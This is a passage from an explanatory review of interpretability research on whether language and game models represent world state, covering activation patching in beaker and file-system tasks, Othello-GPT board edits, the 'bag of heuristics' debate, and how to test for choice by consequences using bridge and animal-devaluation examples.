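The researchers run the encoder on both texts. The words that introduce beaker 2 are identical in A and B, but their vectors differ because the encoder also processes the words in B about draining that beaker. They replace the vectors for the introductory words in run A with those from run B. They leave every other vector in run A unchanged, including those for the instruction to drain beaker 1. The decoder then generates the next instruction from this combined set of vectors.

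If the patched vectors hold the current state of beaker 2, the decoder should treat beakers 1 and 2 as empty, although neither text describes both as empty. It may still write "drain 1 from beaker 3", but it should not write instructions to drain, pour or mix that involve beaker 1 or 2. Checking this automatically requires uniform wording, so the researchers replaced the human-written instructions with ones generated from a template and fine-tuned the models on those.

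The unpatched runs serve as the null edit. The table shows how often the decoder's instruction made sense in each situation.

| Vectors given to the decoder | Both beakers empty (BART / T5) | Beaker 1 empty (BART / T5) | Beaker 2 empty (BART / T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, unpatched | 20.4% / 37.9% | 96.2% / 93.0% | 21.6% / 40.8% |
| Run B, unpatched | 16.1% / 29.1% | 24.1% / 37.9% | 87.7% / 87.2% |
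| Run A with beaker 2 from run B | 57.7% / 75.4% | 86.7% / 86.8% | 64.8% / 84.5% |

The patch raises the share of instructions that fit both beakers being empty to 57.7% for BART and 75.4% for T5, from between 16% and 38% without it. The right-hand column gives the share that fit beaker 2 being empty. For T5, this is 40.8% in the unpatched run A, where beaker 2 is still full, and 87.2% in run B, where the text empties it. The patch raises T5's share to 84.5%, which closes 94% of the gap. For BART, it closes 65%. The side effect on beaker 1 is fairly small, at 6 to 10 percentage points.

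T5's result is close to the best one could expect, because the model sometimes writes a step that uses a beaker its own text has just emptied. BART falls further short, possibly because the other vectors from run A still contain traces of a full beaker 2, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Kim and Schuster object that the patched beaker has always just been drained completely in the text. The vectors might therefore carry only a trace of the word "drain", or something like the "remove tag" that *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports in later models, with no record of what the beaker contains. Kim and Schuster recommend repeating the experiment with instructions that do not give away the result. For example, one could pour 2 units of red into a beaker that already holds 1 and see whether the patched model then drains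 3. The existing edit shows that the decoder uses information about beaker 2 that the encoder has updated, which a probe cannot show. But it is far from showing that the vectors hold a volume and a colour that the decoder uses.

### Edits in text games since then

Li, Nye and Andreas probed the model in both Alchemy and TextWorld but ran the edit only in Alchemy. They therefore did not test whether the model uses the information the probe recovered in TextWorld, where probe scores were higher. Later work on TextWorld has also concentrated on reading the model's internal state. *SelfIE* (2024) had a language model interpret its own activations to identify an object's state. On 3,400 test cases, it did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

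The closest later edit comes from a different text environment. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a small file system in which some files are locked. The models had to archive the unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They ran a model on the unlocked version, patched in activations from the locked version at one layer, and measured the log-probability x of the command to move that file. The recovered fraction

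R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked)

is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the model responds as though the file had been locked from the start. Patching positions in the history gave values of up to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B and 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B.

These fractions describe probabilities, and the effect on behaviour would be smaller. When Qwen3-8B acted without writing out its reasoning, as it did in the patching runs, it moved the file in only 18 of 114 unlocked histories and 4 of 114 locked ones, so even a perfect patch would have changed few commands.

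In a variation on this experiment, the researchers added an event that switched the file's lock without announcing the new setting, so the model had to work it out. In many cases the model's preference still followed the old setting. The patch was most effective in those cases, recovering 0.81 and 0.86 of the difference. An edit can therefore have a large effect on the output even when the model tracks state poorly.

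Other edits in text environments have targeted something other than the state of an object, with weak results:

- Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, worked with ScienceWorld, a text environment of simple science experiments. They found a direction in Llama-2-7B that separates steps likely to lead to success from steps likely to lead to failure. Adding it once, at the third step of each task, raised accuracy by 1.1%.
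- *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports a similar attempt in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The success rate went from 54.7% to 56.0%, which is well within chance. The first three runs showed a gain of 8.9 percentage points and the next two a loss of 10.
- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models' internal beliefs in poker-like and other strategic games. The edits shifted the models' actions consistently, but not by much.

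### How the beaker edit differs from the Othello edits

One would expect a network trained only on Othello games to use the state of the board. BART and T5 were trained on general text, in which beakers are rare, and the probe results suggest that most of the information they encode about objects comes from that training. The beaker experiment is therefore more relevant to ordinary language models than the Othello one, although its English is somewhat artificial because the edit relies on template sentences and on models fine-tuned to produce them.

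The edits by Kenneth Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues rely on a probe and can push a network into an internal state it would never reach by itself. The beaker patch needs no probe, and every vector in it comes from a real run, although the combination is artificial. But it replaces the whole description of a beaker at once, so the result doesn't show which part of those vectors caused the effect.

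The Othello edits test the output more strictly than the beaker edits do. Changing one disc can add legal moves as well as remove them, whereas emptying a beaker only removes options. Any change that made the decoder less likely to mention beaker 2 would improve the score, even if it had nothing to do with the beaker being empty. The edited state is also easy to reach, because any text in which two beakers are drained in a row leads to it. The beaker experiment therefore cannot provide the evidence against memorization that the unreachable Othello boards did.

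Li, Nye and Andreas point out that even in the best case their main probe recovered complete states only 53.8% of the time, in worlds that most people would find very simple. They also say that the edit explains the relationship between state and behaviour only in a general way. It leaves open whether a model that writes something inconsistent has the wrong state or has the right state and fails to use it. Belinda Li's thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models* (2023), later introduced a procedure for telling these errors apart. Where the state was wrong, training on 500 texts annotated with the correct state sometimes helped as much as 1,000 to 9,000 additional ordinary examples. The worlds in the 2021 paper contain only a handful of objects, and Li, Nye and Andreas leave open whether the models could represent the much richer situations that Bender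 and Koller had in mind.

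## The case that the model uses a patchwork of local rules

Othello-GPT responds correctly to edits of its internal board, but this doesn't show how it computes the board from the moves or a prediction from the board. On the patchwork view, the network does each step with a great many narrow rules rather than one general procedure. Each rule covers a few squares and is right most of the time, and when one is wrong, others outweigh it. Researchers often call this a "bag of heuristics". A general procedure for finding legal moves, by contrast, could start from each empty square and look in all eight directions for a line of opposing discs that ends in a friendly one.

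The strongest form of the view also denies that the model has a single internal board on which every prediction depends. This is separate from the claim that the model uses local rules, because hundreds of narrow rules could write to one board and hundreds more could read from it.

The architecture makes narrow rules more plausible. The network has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, and it can't look up the finished board from the previous move. If it finishes each board at the fifth layer, attention can't read the previous board until the sixth, which is too late to help build the current one, so the model has to work from half-finished boards.

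The number of rules needed to find the legal moves is also manageable. Counting every direction and length, there are 960 lines along which a disc placed on one of the 60 playable squares could trap others, an average of 16 per square. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons (the individual units of its MLP step), so the network has room for a separate neuron for each line.

### One rule traced through two layers

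The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one narrow rule from the input to the model's representation of the board. It starts with a game in which the model's record of cell C4 changes between layers. After the first layer, the probe assigns about equal probability to C4 belonging to either player. After the second, it correctly assigns C4 to the opponent.

The residual stream is a sum, so this change can be split into contributions from individual components. Most of it comes from the second layer's MLP, and the largest share, about 37%, comes from one neuron. When this neuron fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". It fires largely because a neuron in the first layer has detected the move A4. A disc on A4, at the top edge of the board, can capture discs down column 4, so it is reasonable to assign those squares to the player who has just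 moved.

But A4 can also capture along its row or a diagonal, so the rule is sometimes wrong. In 37 of the 50 games examined, B4 and C4 both belong to the opponent after A4. In six games one of them is empty, and the neuron doesn't fire. In the other seven, at least one of them belongs to the player about to move, and the neuron fires anyway. Later layers correct all seven mistakes, the last of them at the fifth layer.

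The case study also explains how the model checks that B4 is occupied. Another neuron in the first layer fires when A4 is played before B4, and it suppresses the neuron that carries the rule. If B4 has already appeared in the game, three attention heads switch this suppression off. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, describes a similar use of attention for empty squares in general, with some first-layer heads passing the information that a square has been played to later positions. The full rule is therefore:

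A4 has just been played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied → B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent.

This rule accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change at C4. Two more neurons that push squares below A4 towards the opponent also contribute. The patchwork view predicts overlapping rules like these, which err and get corrected. Still, this is one rule at one edge of the board, and the case study's suggestion that the model builds the whole board this way is only a conjecture.

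### An automated search for rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched the network systematically for such rules. Earlier work had found neurons that detect a particular line of discs and promote the move that the line makes legal. To find more, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict how strongly the neuron fires from a series of yes-or-no tests. A test can check the state of a square, the latest move, or whether a disc has just changed colour. Each tree applies at most four tests in a row, so it can capture only rules with a few conditions. Singh and colleagues joined the conditions along each path to strong firing with AND, then joined the paths with OR, to get a readable description of the neuron.

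The trees worked best in the sixth and seventh of the eight layers. In the sixth, they explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation. The short rules therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute. The other neurons in the layer may follow longer rules, or may be interpretable only in groups.

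Singh and colleagues ran a finer test for all 60 squares, silencing the neurons for one line at a time. For example, H3 can be legal because of a diagonal through G4 to F5 or because of a column through G3 to F3. If the diagonal has its own neurons, silencing them should reduce the probability of H3 when only the diagonal makes it legal, and should reduce it much less when only the column does. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of positions where the move's legality depended on the silenced line, compared with 9.4% of positions where it depended on the other line. Outside the central 16 squares, the figures were 34.4% and 7.9%.

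This is good evidence that the model handles different lines with different neurons, which a single general procedure would not need to do. But in about 71% of the targeted positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. These could be additional narrow rules with the same effect, or something more general.

They also cite evidence that the model uses more than narrow rules to build the board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar identified global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. These circuits are closer to how a program would track the board than to the kind of rules the trees can describe. They also fit the earlier finding that removing the model's "flipped" mark for a disc changes its predicted moves.

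### Legal moves before a finished board

If every prediction depended on a complete board, the model would have to compute the whole board before it could find the legal moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer in each position at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly. They also converted each layer's activations directly into move predictions, as the model normally does only after the last layer, and found the earliest layer at which these were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe read the whole board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on.

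Finding the legal moves doesn't require all 64 squares, so the researchers relaxed the test, first to 90% of the squares and then to only the squares that make each legal move playable. In late positions, the legal moves still often came first.

They suggest that the model may use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The model could then do well by combining emptiness with a rough feature such as being on the border. The probes also read the board less accurately at this stage, possibly because the shortcut makes an exact board unnecessary, or because the model relies on the shortcut when it fails to compute the board. Cao and colleagues found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves also rises late in the game.

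The model also makes more errors after a player has to pass. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that followed a pass, so the error rate after a pass was more than 20 times the overall rate. The list of moves does not show passes, and a pass breaks the alternation between players that some of the attention heads rely on.

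However, edits to the board still work late in the game, with an average of only 0.112 errors after move 30. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations: the model may have several circuits for finding legal moves, or it may make a rough prediction in its early layers and refine it later using the board.

The edits show that the model's final predictions don't depend only on which squares are empty, since changing a disc's owner leaves its square occupied. They are weaker evidence against a shortcut based on the colours of a few nearby discs. The researchers added their vector at every layer, so such a shortcut could have used the altered colour too.

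### Same board, different moves

Two games can reach the same board through different orders of moves. A model that predicts from the board should allow the same continuations in both games, while a model whose rules are tied to particular sequences might not. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a test that doesn't require access to activations.

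"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that counting legal predictions isn't enough to show that a model tracks the state of a game. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it has no information about the board.

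Their compression test uses two games that have reached the same board. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model allows after one game, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%, and check whether it also allows them after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure. Their distinction test uses two different boards and checks whether the model separates them correctly. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

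The researchers also tested the models with detours. During a game, they sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with another legal one, then checked whether the rest of its moves were legal.

| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Legal games with 1% random detours | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |
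| Trained on tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported | not reported |

Both trained models played legally in essentially every game without detours. A full game lasts about 60 moves, so at a detour rate of 1%, roughly 45% of games contain at least one forced move. The tournament model failed to complete 34% of games legally at that rate, so a single forced move was usually enough to make it fail. The random-game model still completed 97% of its games legally when the researchers replaced half of its moves with the legal moves it assigned the lowest probability.

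The compression score of zero is a little unfair to the tournament model. The model learned to predict strong players' moves, so the probability it gives a legal but bad move can easily fall just above the 1% threshold after one game and just below it after another. The detour test is fairer because it requires only legal play. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of strategy in the training games, because the tournament model trained on far fewer games.

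The random-game model's success is evidence against rules tied to remembered sequences, but not against rules about squares, such as the A4 rule. A large enough set of rules about squares would give the same answer for a board whichever sequence of moves led to it.

### What carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether models trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences, and examined its answers on other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that works from the board should give the same answer to sequences that reach the same board, and often different answers to sequences that reach different ones. All the sequences were openings that reordered the same moves, so the model could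 not tell boards apart by which squares had been played.

Training a transformer on Othello barely changed its score for treating the same board alike and lowered its score for telling different boards apart. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, while a transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843.

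The trained model was particularly likely to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when their legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. In a related test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Mamba, a model with a different architecture, often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right legal moves. They conclude that such models often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, which they see as support for the bag-of-heuristics account.

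However, other results in the same paper show that pretraining on Othello helps a lot when the new task is a natural question about the board. The pretrained transformer identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It identified which half of the board held more black discs with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5%. The pretrained model clearly carries information about the board that is useful for other tasks.

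The random-label test may also underestimate that information. Fine-tuning normally attaches the new task to the last layer, where legal moves are the easiest thing to read from a network trained to output them. A network with a bias towards legal moves in that layer could still represent the full board in its middle layers.

### Can rules compute a state?

The A4 rule changes the model's record of who owns B4, C4 and D4 rather than predicting a move, and it does so along the same directions that the probes read and the edits change. A network can therefore compute its board with narrow rules and still use that board to choose moves. The neurons that detect lines also seem to use the board, since Singh and colleagues found that their trees worked about as well with the model's own represented board as with the true one.

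A model can also have many narrow rules and still follow a general one. A processor running a program that finds legal moves carries out a long series of small comparisons, and the general rule is visible only in the source code. A network that has to check 60 squares in parallel would need many copies of the same check even if it followed a general rule.

For the edits, it matters whether the rules all use the same internal board. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested this on a new model of the same size. They trained a small network to convert boards into activations, then overwrote the whole residual stream at one layer with the activation for an altered board. This worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. They conclude that the model compresses the game into a board by that depth, and that its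 later layers find the legal moves without using the history. In the original model, the neurons that detect lines are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, as expected if they use a board completed by the fifth.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the model stored a second copy of the board. They removed the directions their probe used from the activations after the sixth layer and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states. The model could still hold a second copy in some nonlinear form, but there was no second linear copy that a separate set of rules could be based on.

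The table compares three accounts of the model with the main results.

| Result | General procedure with a board | Narrow rules with a shared board | Narrow rules without a shared board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one disc produces the right moves | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| The same edit works on unreachable boards | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Changing a disc's owner still works late in the game | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
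| An activation computed from a board alone can replace the model's own | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Silencing some neurons mainly affects one line | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Late in the game, legal moves appear before the board is complete | Not expected | Possible | Expected |

Narrow rules that all use the same internal board predict the successful edits as well as a general procedure does. This includes the edits to unreachable boards, which are strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on memorized games. In the game E3, D3, C4, for example, turning D5 black adds the move D6 and removes B3. No game can reach that board, but the lines of discs that determine whether these two moves are legal occur in many ordinary games, so two neurons that detect lines could account for the whole change.

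Editing several discs at once, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish these two accounts either, because each neuron would respond to the new values on its own line. Researchers have to study the neurons to do that.

The successful edits count heavily against narrow rules without a shared board. If some rules went straight from the list of moves to a prediction, they would keep promoting the moves that were legal before the edit, because the edit doesn't change the list. The original edits by Li and colleagues left so few errors that any such rules must be too weak to affect the outcome in most positions. The *MetaOthello* models are further evidence against narrow rules. They use one board format for two versions of the game, which would be a strange coincidence if the rules for each version had nothing in common.

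A network does not necessarily learn a shared board. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same network on three simplified versions of Othello. In two of them, a player may place a disc next to any of their own, and in two of them, discs never change colour. The table scores each edit from −1 (the prediction still fits the real board) to +1 (it fits the edited board), counting only the squares whose legality the edit should change.

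| Version of the game | Vector addition | Replacing the whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Placement next to one's own disc, with captures | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Placement next to one's own disc, no colour changes | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no colour changes | −0.95 | −0.93 |

A linear probe could read the board accurately in all four versions. In the fourth, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour and the model never has to represent colour separately. The third version is more surprising because its legal moves do depend on who owns which disc. In that version, replacing the whole activation could change a single disc only when the researchers fitted their conversion to a single point in the game, where it scored +0.86. Without that restriction, it still scored +0.88 when they changed two discs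 of opposite colours at once, provided that a game could reach the resulting board.

Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules leave a network with fewer shortcuts that predict as well as the full board. If so, captures make a shared board useful to compute in standard Othello, and a network trained on an easier game can do without one even when a probe reads the board perfectly.

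## The case that following a state is not choosing by consequences

A model's output may follow every edit to its represented state without being chosen for its consequences. For example, if someone warms a thermostat's sensor by hand, the thermostat turns the heating off although the room is still cold. The edit succeeds because the output follows the recorded temperature, but the thermostat cannot predict what the heating would do to the room. A sequence model is far more complicated and may well make such predictions, but editing its record of the present is a poor way to test whether it does.

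### What a causal world model has to do

The most careful definition of a world model in this literature leaves the question open on purpose. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues cut a network f in two at some middle layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into activations z, and the second part, f₂, turns z into the output. A simple function g, such as a linear probe, reads a state of the world from z. The represented state is causally complete if some function φ₂ satisfies

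f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

so that anyone who knew the state could compute the network's entire output without looking at the rest of z. This is a lot to ask, and the paper's authors doubt that anyone will find such a state inside ChatGPT. Their weaker condition concerns one aspect of the output, which a function h picks out:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

A network with a state that meets this condition has a causal world model. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracks the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron determines the sentiment of the text but not the next character. Likewise, the board in Othello-GPT determines which moves are legal, and the equation holds only approximately. The condition can also hold for only some inputs.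 Li and colleagues classify the beaker experiment as evidence for a local world model, since nobody has shown that the represented beakers help explain the model's output on other kinds of text.

In both equations, φ₂ takes in a state and returns an output, with no later state and no comparison between options. The paper's opening example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network could satisfy the definition by turning the robot left whenever there is a wall in front of it, or by working out where each turn would take the robot and picking the one that reaches the most dirt. Li and colleagues write that they don't require any ability to simulate the results of actions, and they name a joint model of states, actions and results as an important extension for later work.

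In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act from rewards, "world model" usually means a model of what each action leads to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) objects that the term covers predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Much of the disagreement about Othello-GPT comes from this ambiguity. The network has a world model in the sense that it represents the current state of the board, but the edits provide no evidence that it models what each move leads to.

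### Maps, orreries and their users

In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, with the solar system as an example. A map shows how far Saturn is from the Sun but not where it will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because its gears fix the orbits. Answering that question requires a full physical simulation.

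Andreas puts language models somewhere between maps and orreries. In ordinary text generation they look things up or run very simple simulations, and they may do more with tools or written intermediate steps. Andreas compares some edits to ripping out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere. Researchers can edit a model so that it represents Sundar Pichai as Apple's chief executive, but its representation of Google doesn't change to match. To produce everything that would follow from the change, they would have to do much more than alter one record.

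One could object that tracking a state already takes more than a map. To know what a beaker holds after "pour the last red beaker into beaker 1", a model has to work out what pouring does. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* suggests that a model that tracks who is doing what in a story might count as orrery-like.

This is a fair objection, and any model that tracks states well probably does encode some knowledge of what actions do. But the model applies that knowledge to actions the text has already reported. To choose by consequences, it would have to apply the same knowledge to several actions not yet taken, keep the results separate from its record of the present, and compare them. A system can contain a world model without using it this way, just as someone can own an orrery without using it to make decisions. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* points out that world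 models of all these kinds are tools that need a user, and that what plays the part of the user inside a brain or a machine is still poorly understood.

Wu distinguishes map users from mapmakers, rather than following a state from choosing by consequences, but the form of the argument is useful here. Two systems with the same map and search procedure give identical answers to every question about routes, yet it may be that only one can draw a new map from reports about a new environment. Under Wu's framework, the edits to Othello-GPT show that the model uses its internal board to predict moves, but leave open whether it could learn another game from examples.

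Wu's map user plans by searching through the passages for the shortest route, which involves working out where each one leads. So a system can choose by consequences without being able to learn a new map, and Wu's distinction does not settle the question about choice. It is still relevant here because it shows that two systems can agree on every test of one kind and yet differ in a way that such tests can't detect.

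### The bridge

Suppose a traveller wants to reach a town across a river. Arriving is worth 10 points. Taking the short way, over a drawbridge, subtracts 1 point, and taking the long way round subtracts 4. The state s records whether the bridge is down (crossable) or up.

One kind of traveller follows a direct policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Here the policy is to cross if the bridge is down and go round if it is up. The traveller may have learned this by copying thousands of sensible people, and need not know why they acted as they did.

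The other kind makes a model-based choice, taking the action that maximizes

Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and V(s′) is what that outcome is worth after subtracting the cost of the trip. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the general version for longer tasks:

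Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

In this version, R is the immediate payoff, V(s′) is the value of everything afterwards, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. For a single trip, including the cost in V is simpler.

With the bridge down, crossing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and going round is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so both travellers cross. If we edit the state from "bridge down" to "bridge up", both go round. The direct policy does so because it has a rule for this state. The model-based traveller does so because it predicts that it would lose 1 by trying to cross, without getting across, for a total of −1.

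Next, we leave the state at "bridge down" and edit only the outcome of crossing, so that it leads to a flooded bank worth 0. Crossing is now worth 0 − 1 = −1. The model-based traveller goes round, but the traveller with a direct policy still crosses, because that policy contains nothing that represents where crossing leads.

| Edit | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Model-based choice | Direct policy |
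|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | Cross | Cross |
| State changed to "bridge up" | −1 | 6 | Go round | Go round |
| Crossing leads to a flooded bank | −1 | 6 | Go round | Cross |

The state s appears in both formulas, so changing it can change both outputs. If the direct policy has learned the best action for every state, the two systems will agree after any edit that replaces one state with another. The Othello edits were all edits of s, so they could not have distinguished the two systems.

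Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which contained no strategy to learn, so working out which move leads to a better position would not have improved its predictions. The results of editing its internal state are therefore not evidence against model-based choice in sequence models generally.

The flood edit also allows a finer test than a single switch. If crossing leads to the flooded bank with probability p, it is worth

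(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−1) = 9 − 10p

and a model-based traveller should start going round once p exceeds 0.3. If the long way costs 7 instead of 4, that threshold should move to 0.6. Testing whether the switch happens at the right place, and moves when it should, makes it much harder to mistake general confusion after an edit for a change of mind.

Researchers can make this edit only if they can find a network's representation of what crossing would lead to, separate from its representation of the present. A network with a direct policy has no such separate representation. But failing to find one wouldn't prove that the network has a direct policy, because the probe may have missed it.

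### The same problem in animals

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. A rat may press a lever because it expects food or because pressing has been rewarded in that cage before, and its ordinary behaviour looks the same either way.

The classic solution is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. An animal learns that the left lever gives pellets of one flavour and the right lever gives pellets of another. Experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. They return the animal to the levers and record which one it presses, without delivering any food. An animal that predicts what each lever leads to should avoid the one that gave the devalued flavour. If it relies only on how much reward each lever has given in the past, it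 should show no preference.

Every part of this design has a counterpart in the bridge example. The cage and levers look the same as before, so the state hasn't changed. The illness changes V(s′) for only one outcome. Withholding the food keeps the animal from learning from new results during the test, much as researchers leave a network's weights unchanged during an edit. The second lever controls for a general loss of appetite. A good edit experiment needs a similar control because damaging a network might make every option less likely.

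According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of research on how rats learn mazes, Adams, Dickinson and their colleagues began using devaluation to test for habits in the 1980s. More recently, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* devalued food by letting mice fill up on it instead of making them ill. Mice that had learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food got 45 minutes to eat either that flavour or a different one. After limited training, they pressed significantly less if they had just filled up on the flavour the lever had given.

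Akam and colleagues note that animals' learned actions usually respond to devaluation at first but can stop responding after a lot of training. The animal presses the same lever for the same food throughout, but the process behind the pressing changes. There is no obvious reason the same couldn't happen in a neural network. If it did, testing one version of a model would not establish whether a later version chooses by consequences.

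Devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth, whereas the flood edit changes which outcome an action leads to. Russek and colleagues trace tests of both kinds to Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In a detour test, a rat learns the shortest path to food and then discovers that a barrier blocks it. A model-based learner that knows about the barrier can find the next-best path at once, but a model-free learner, which stores only the long-run value of its options, needs new trials first. Russek and colleagues stress that the two learners differ in kind, not just in learning speed.

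It matters which of the two tests researchers use, because some systems pass one and fail the other. The main example is the successor representation, a stored summary of how often each place eventually leads to each other place. To value an option, the system multiplies those frequencies by the current rewards and adds the results. If the town loses its appeal, the value of heading for it drops immediately. But if the far bank floods, the stored summary still connects the bridge to the town, so the system keeps crossing until it relearns the summary.

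*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tests the two changes separately in people. Participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Later they saw only the second half of each sequence, in which the experimenters had swapped either the rewards or the final pictures. They then chose between the two opening pictures, which they hadn't seen since the change. Swapping the final pictures is the closest parallel to the flood edit. People have more difficulty adjusting to that swap than to swapped rewards, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, which repeats another group's description of the pattern as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". A language model that responded to a change in what an outcome is worth might have only this kind of habit.

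### Could a direct policy imitate the switch?

An obvious objection to the bridge example is that the direct policy's state contains too little information. If the state records both whether the bridge is down and whether the far bank is flooded, there are four possible states. A policy trained on all four will have learned to go round when the bridge is down and the bank is flooded. The flood edit will then change the direct policy's choice too, although the policy still makes no predictions.

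Akam and colleagues show how easily this can happen in a real test. They simulated agents on a simplified version of a widely used task for telling model-based from model-free choice. Action A leads to place *a* on 80% of trials and to place *b* on the rest, and action B does the reverse. At any time, one place gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the two probabilities swap from time to time.

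The informative trials are those on which an agent chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and gets a reward there. An agent that only repeats rewarded choices will choose A again. A model-based agent will choose B, since B is the usual way to reach *b*. Choosing B doesn't prove that an agent is looking ahead, though, because an agent with the fixed rule "after a reward in *b*, choose B" does the same thing. A more refined agent, which estimates from recent rewards which place is currently better and then applies a fixed rule, got about as much reward as the model-based one and behaved almost identically. Telling these two apart required fitting models to large amounts of simulated data.

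As a remedy, they propose occasionally reversing which action usually leads to which place. This breaks any fixed rule that links a reward in *b* to action B, while a model-based agent only has to update its estimate of where each action leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design for the same reason.

The equivalent test for an edited network uses combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose that in training the bridge always leads to a dry bank, and flooded banks come up only on trips by ferry. A direct policy has no rule for a bridge that leads to a flooded bank, but a model-based traveller can combine "crossing leads to the far bank" with "the far bank is flooded" the first time both are true.

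A network that doesn't choose by consequences might still get the right answer by luck, because it could generalize from a crude rule such as "avoid the short way when there is a flood." Varying the cost of the detour can expose such a rule. With a 40% chance of flooding, the traveller should go round if the detour costs 4 and cross if it costs 7, but the crude rule gives the same answer both times, so it gets one wrong. If the experiment varies ten yes-or-no facts independently, there are 1,024 combinations, and researchers can leave most of them out of the training data. A system that does well on the omitted combinations is either combining facts about consequences or using rules so numerous and well matched that its ability to imitate this would itself need explaining.

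Behaviour alone can't rule out a fixed rule that responds to a state. Akam and colleagues concede that even with reversals, such a rule could work if its state were complicated enough. They see the difference between following a rule and choosing by consequences as closer to a spectrum than a strict division, and suggest using brain recordings where behaviour is ambiguous. Researchers can go further with artificial networks by changing the predicted outcome itself, as some have already done with networks that appear to form plans.

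### Must a capable agent know the consequences?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned what its actions lead to. This holds whatever the agent's design, so it applies to direct policies too.

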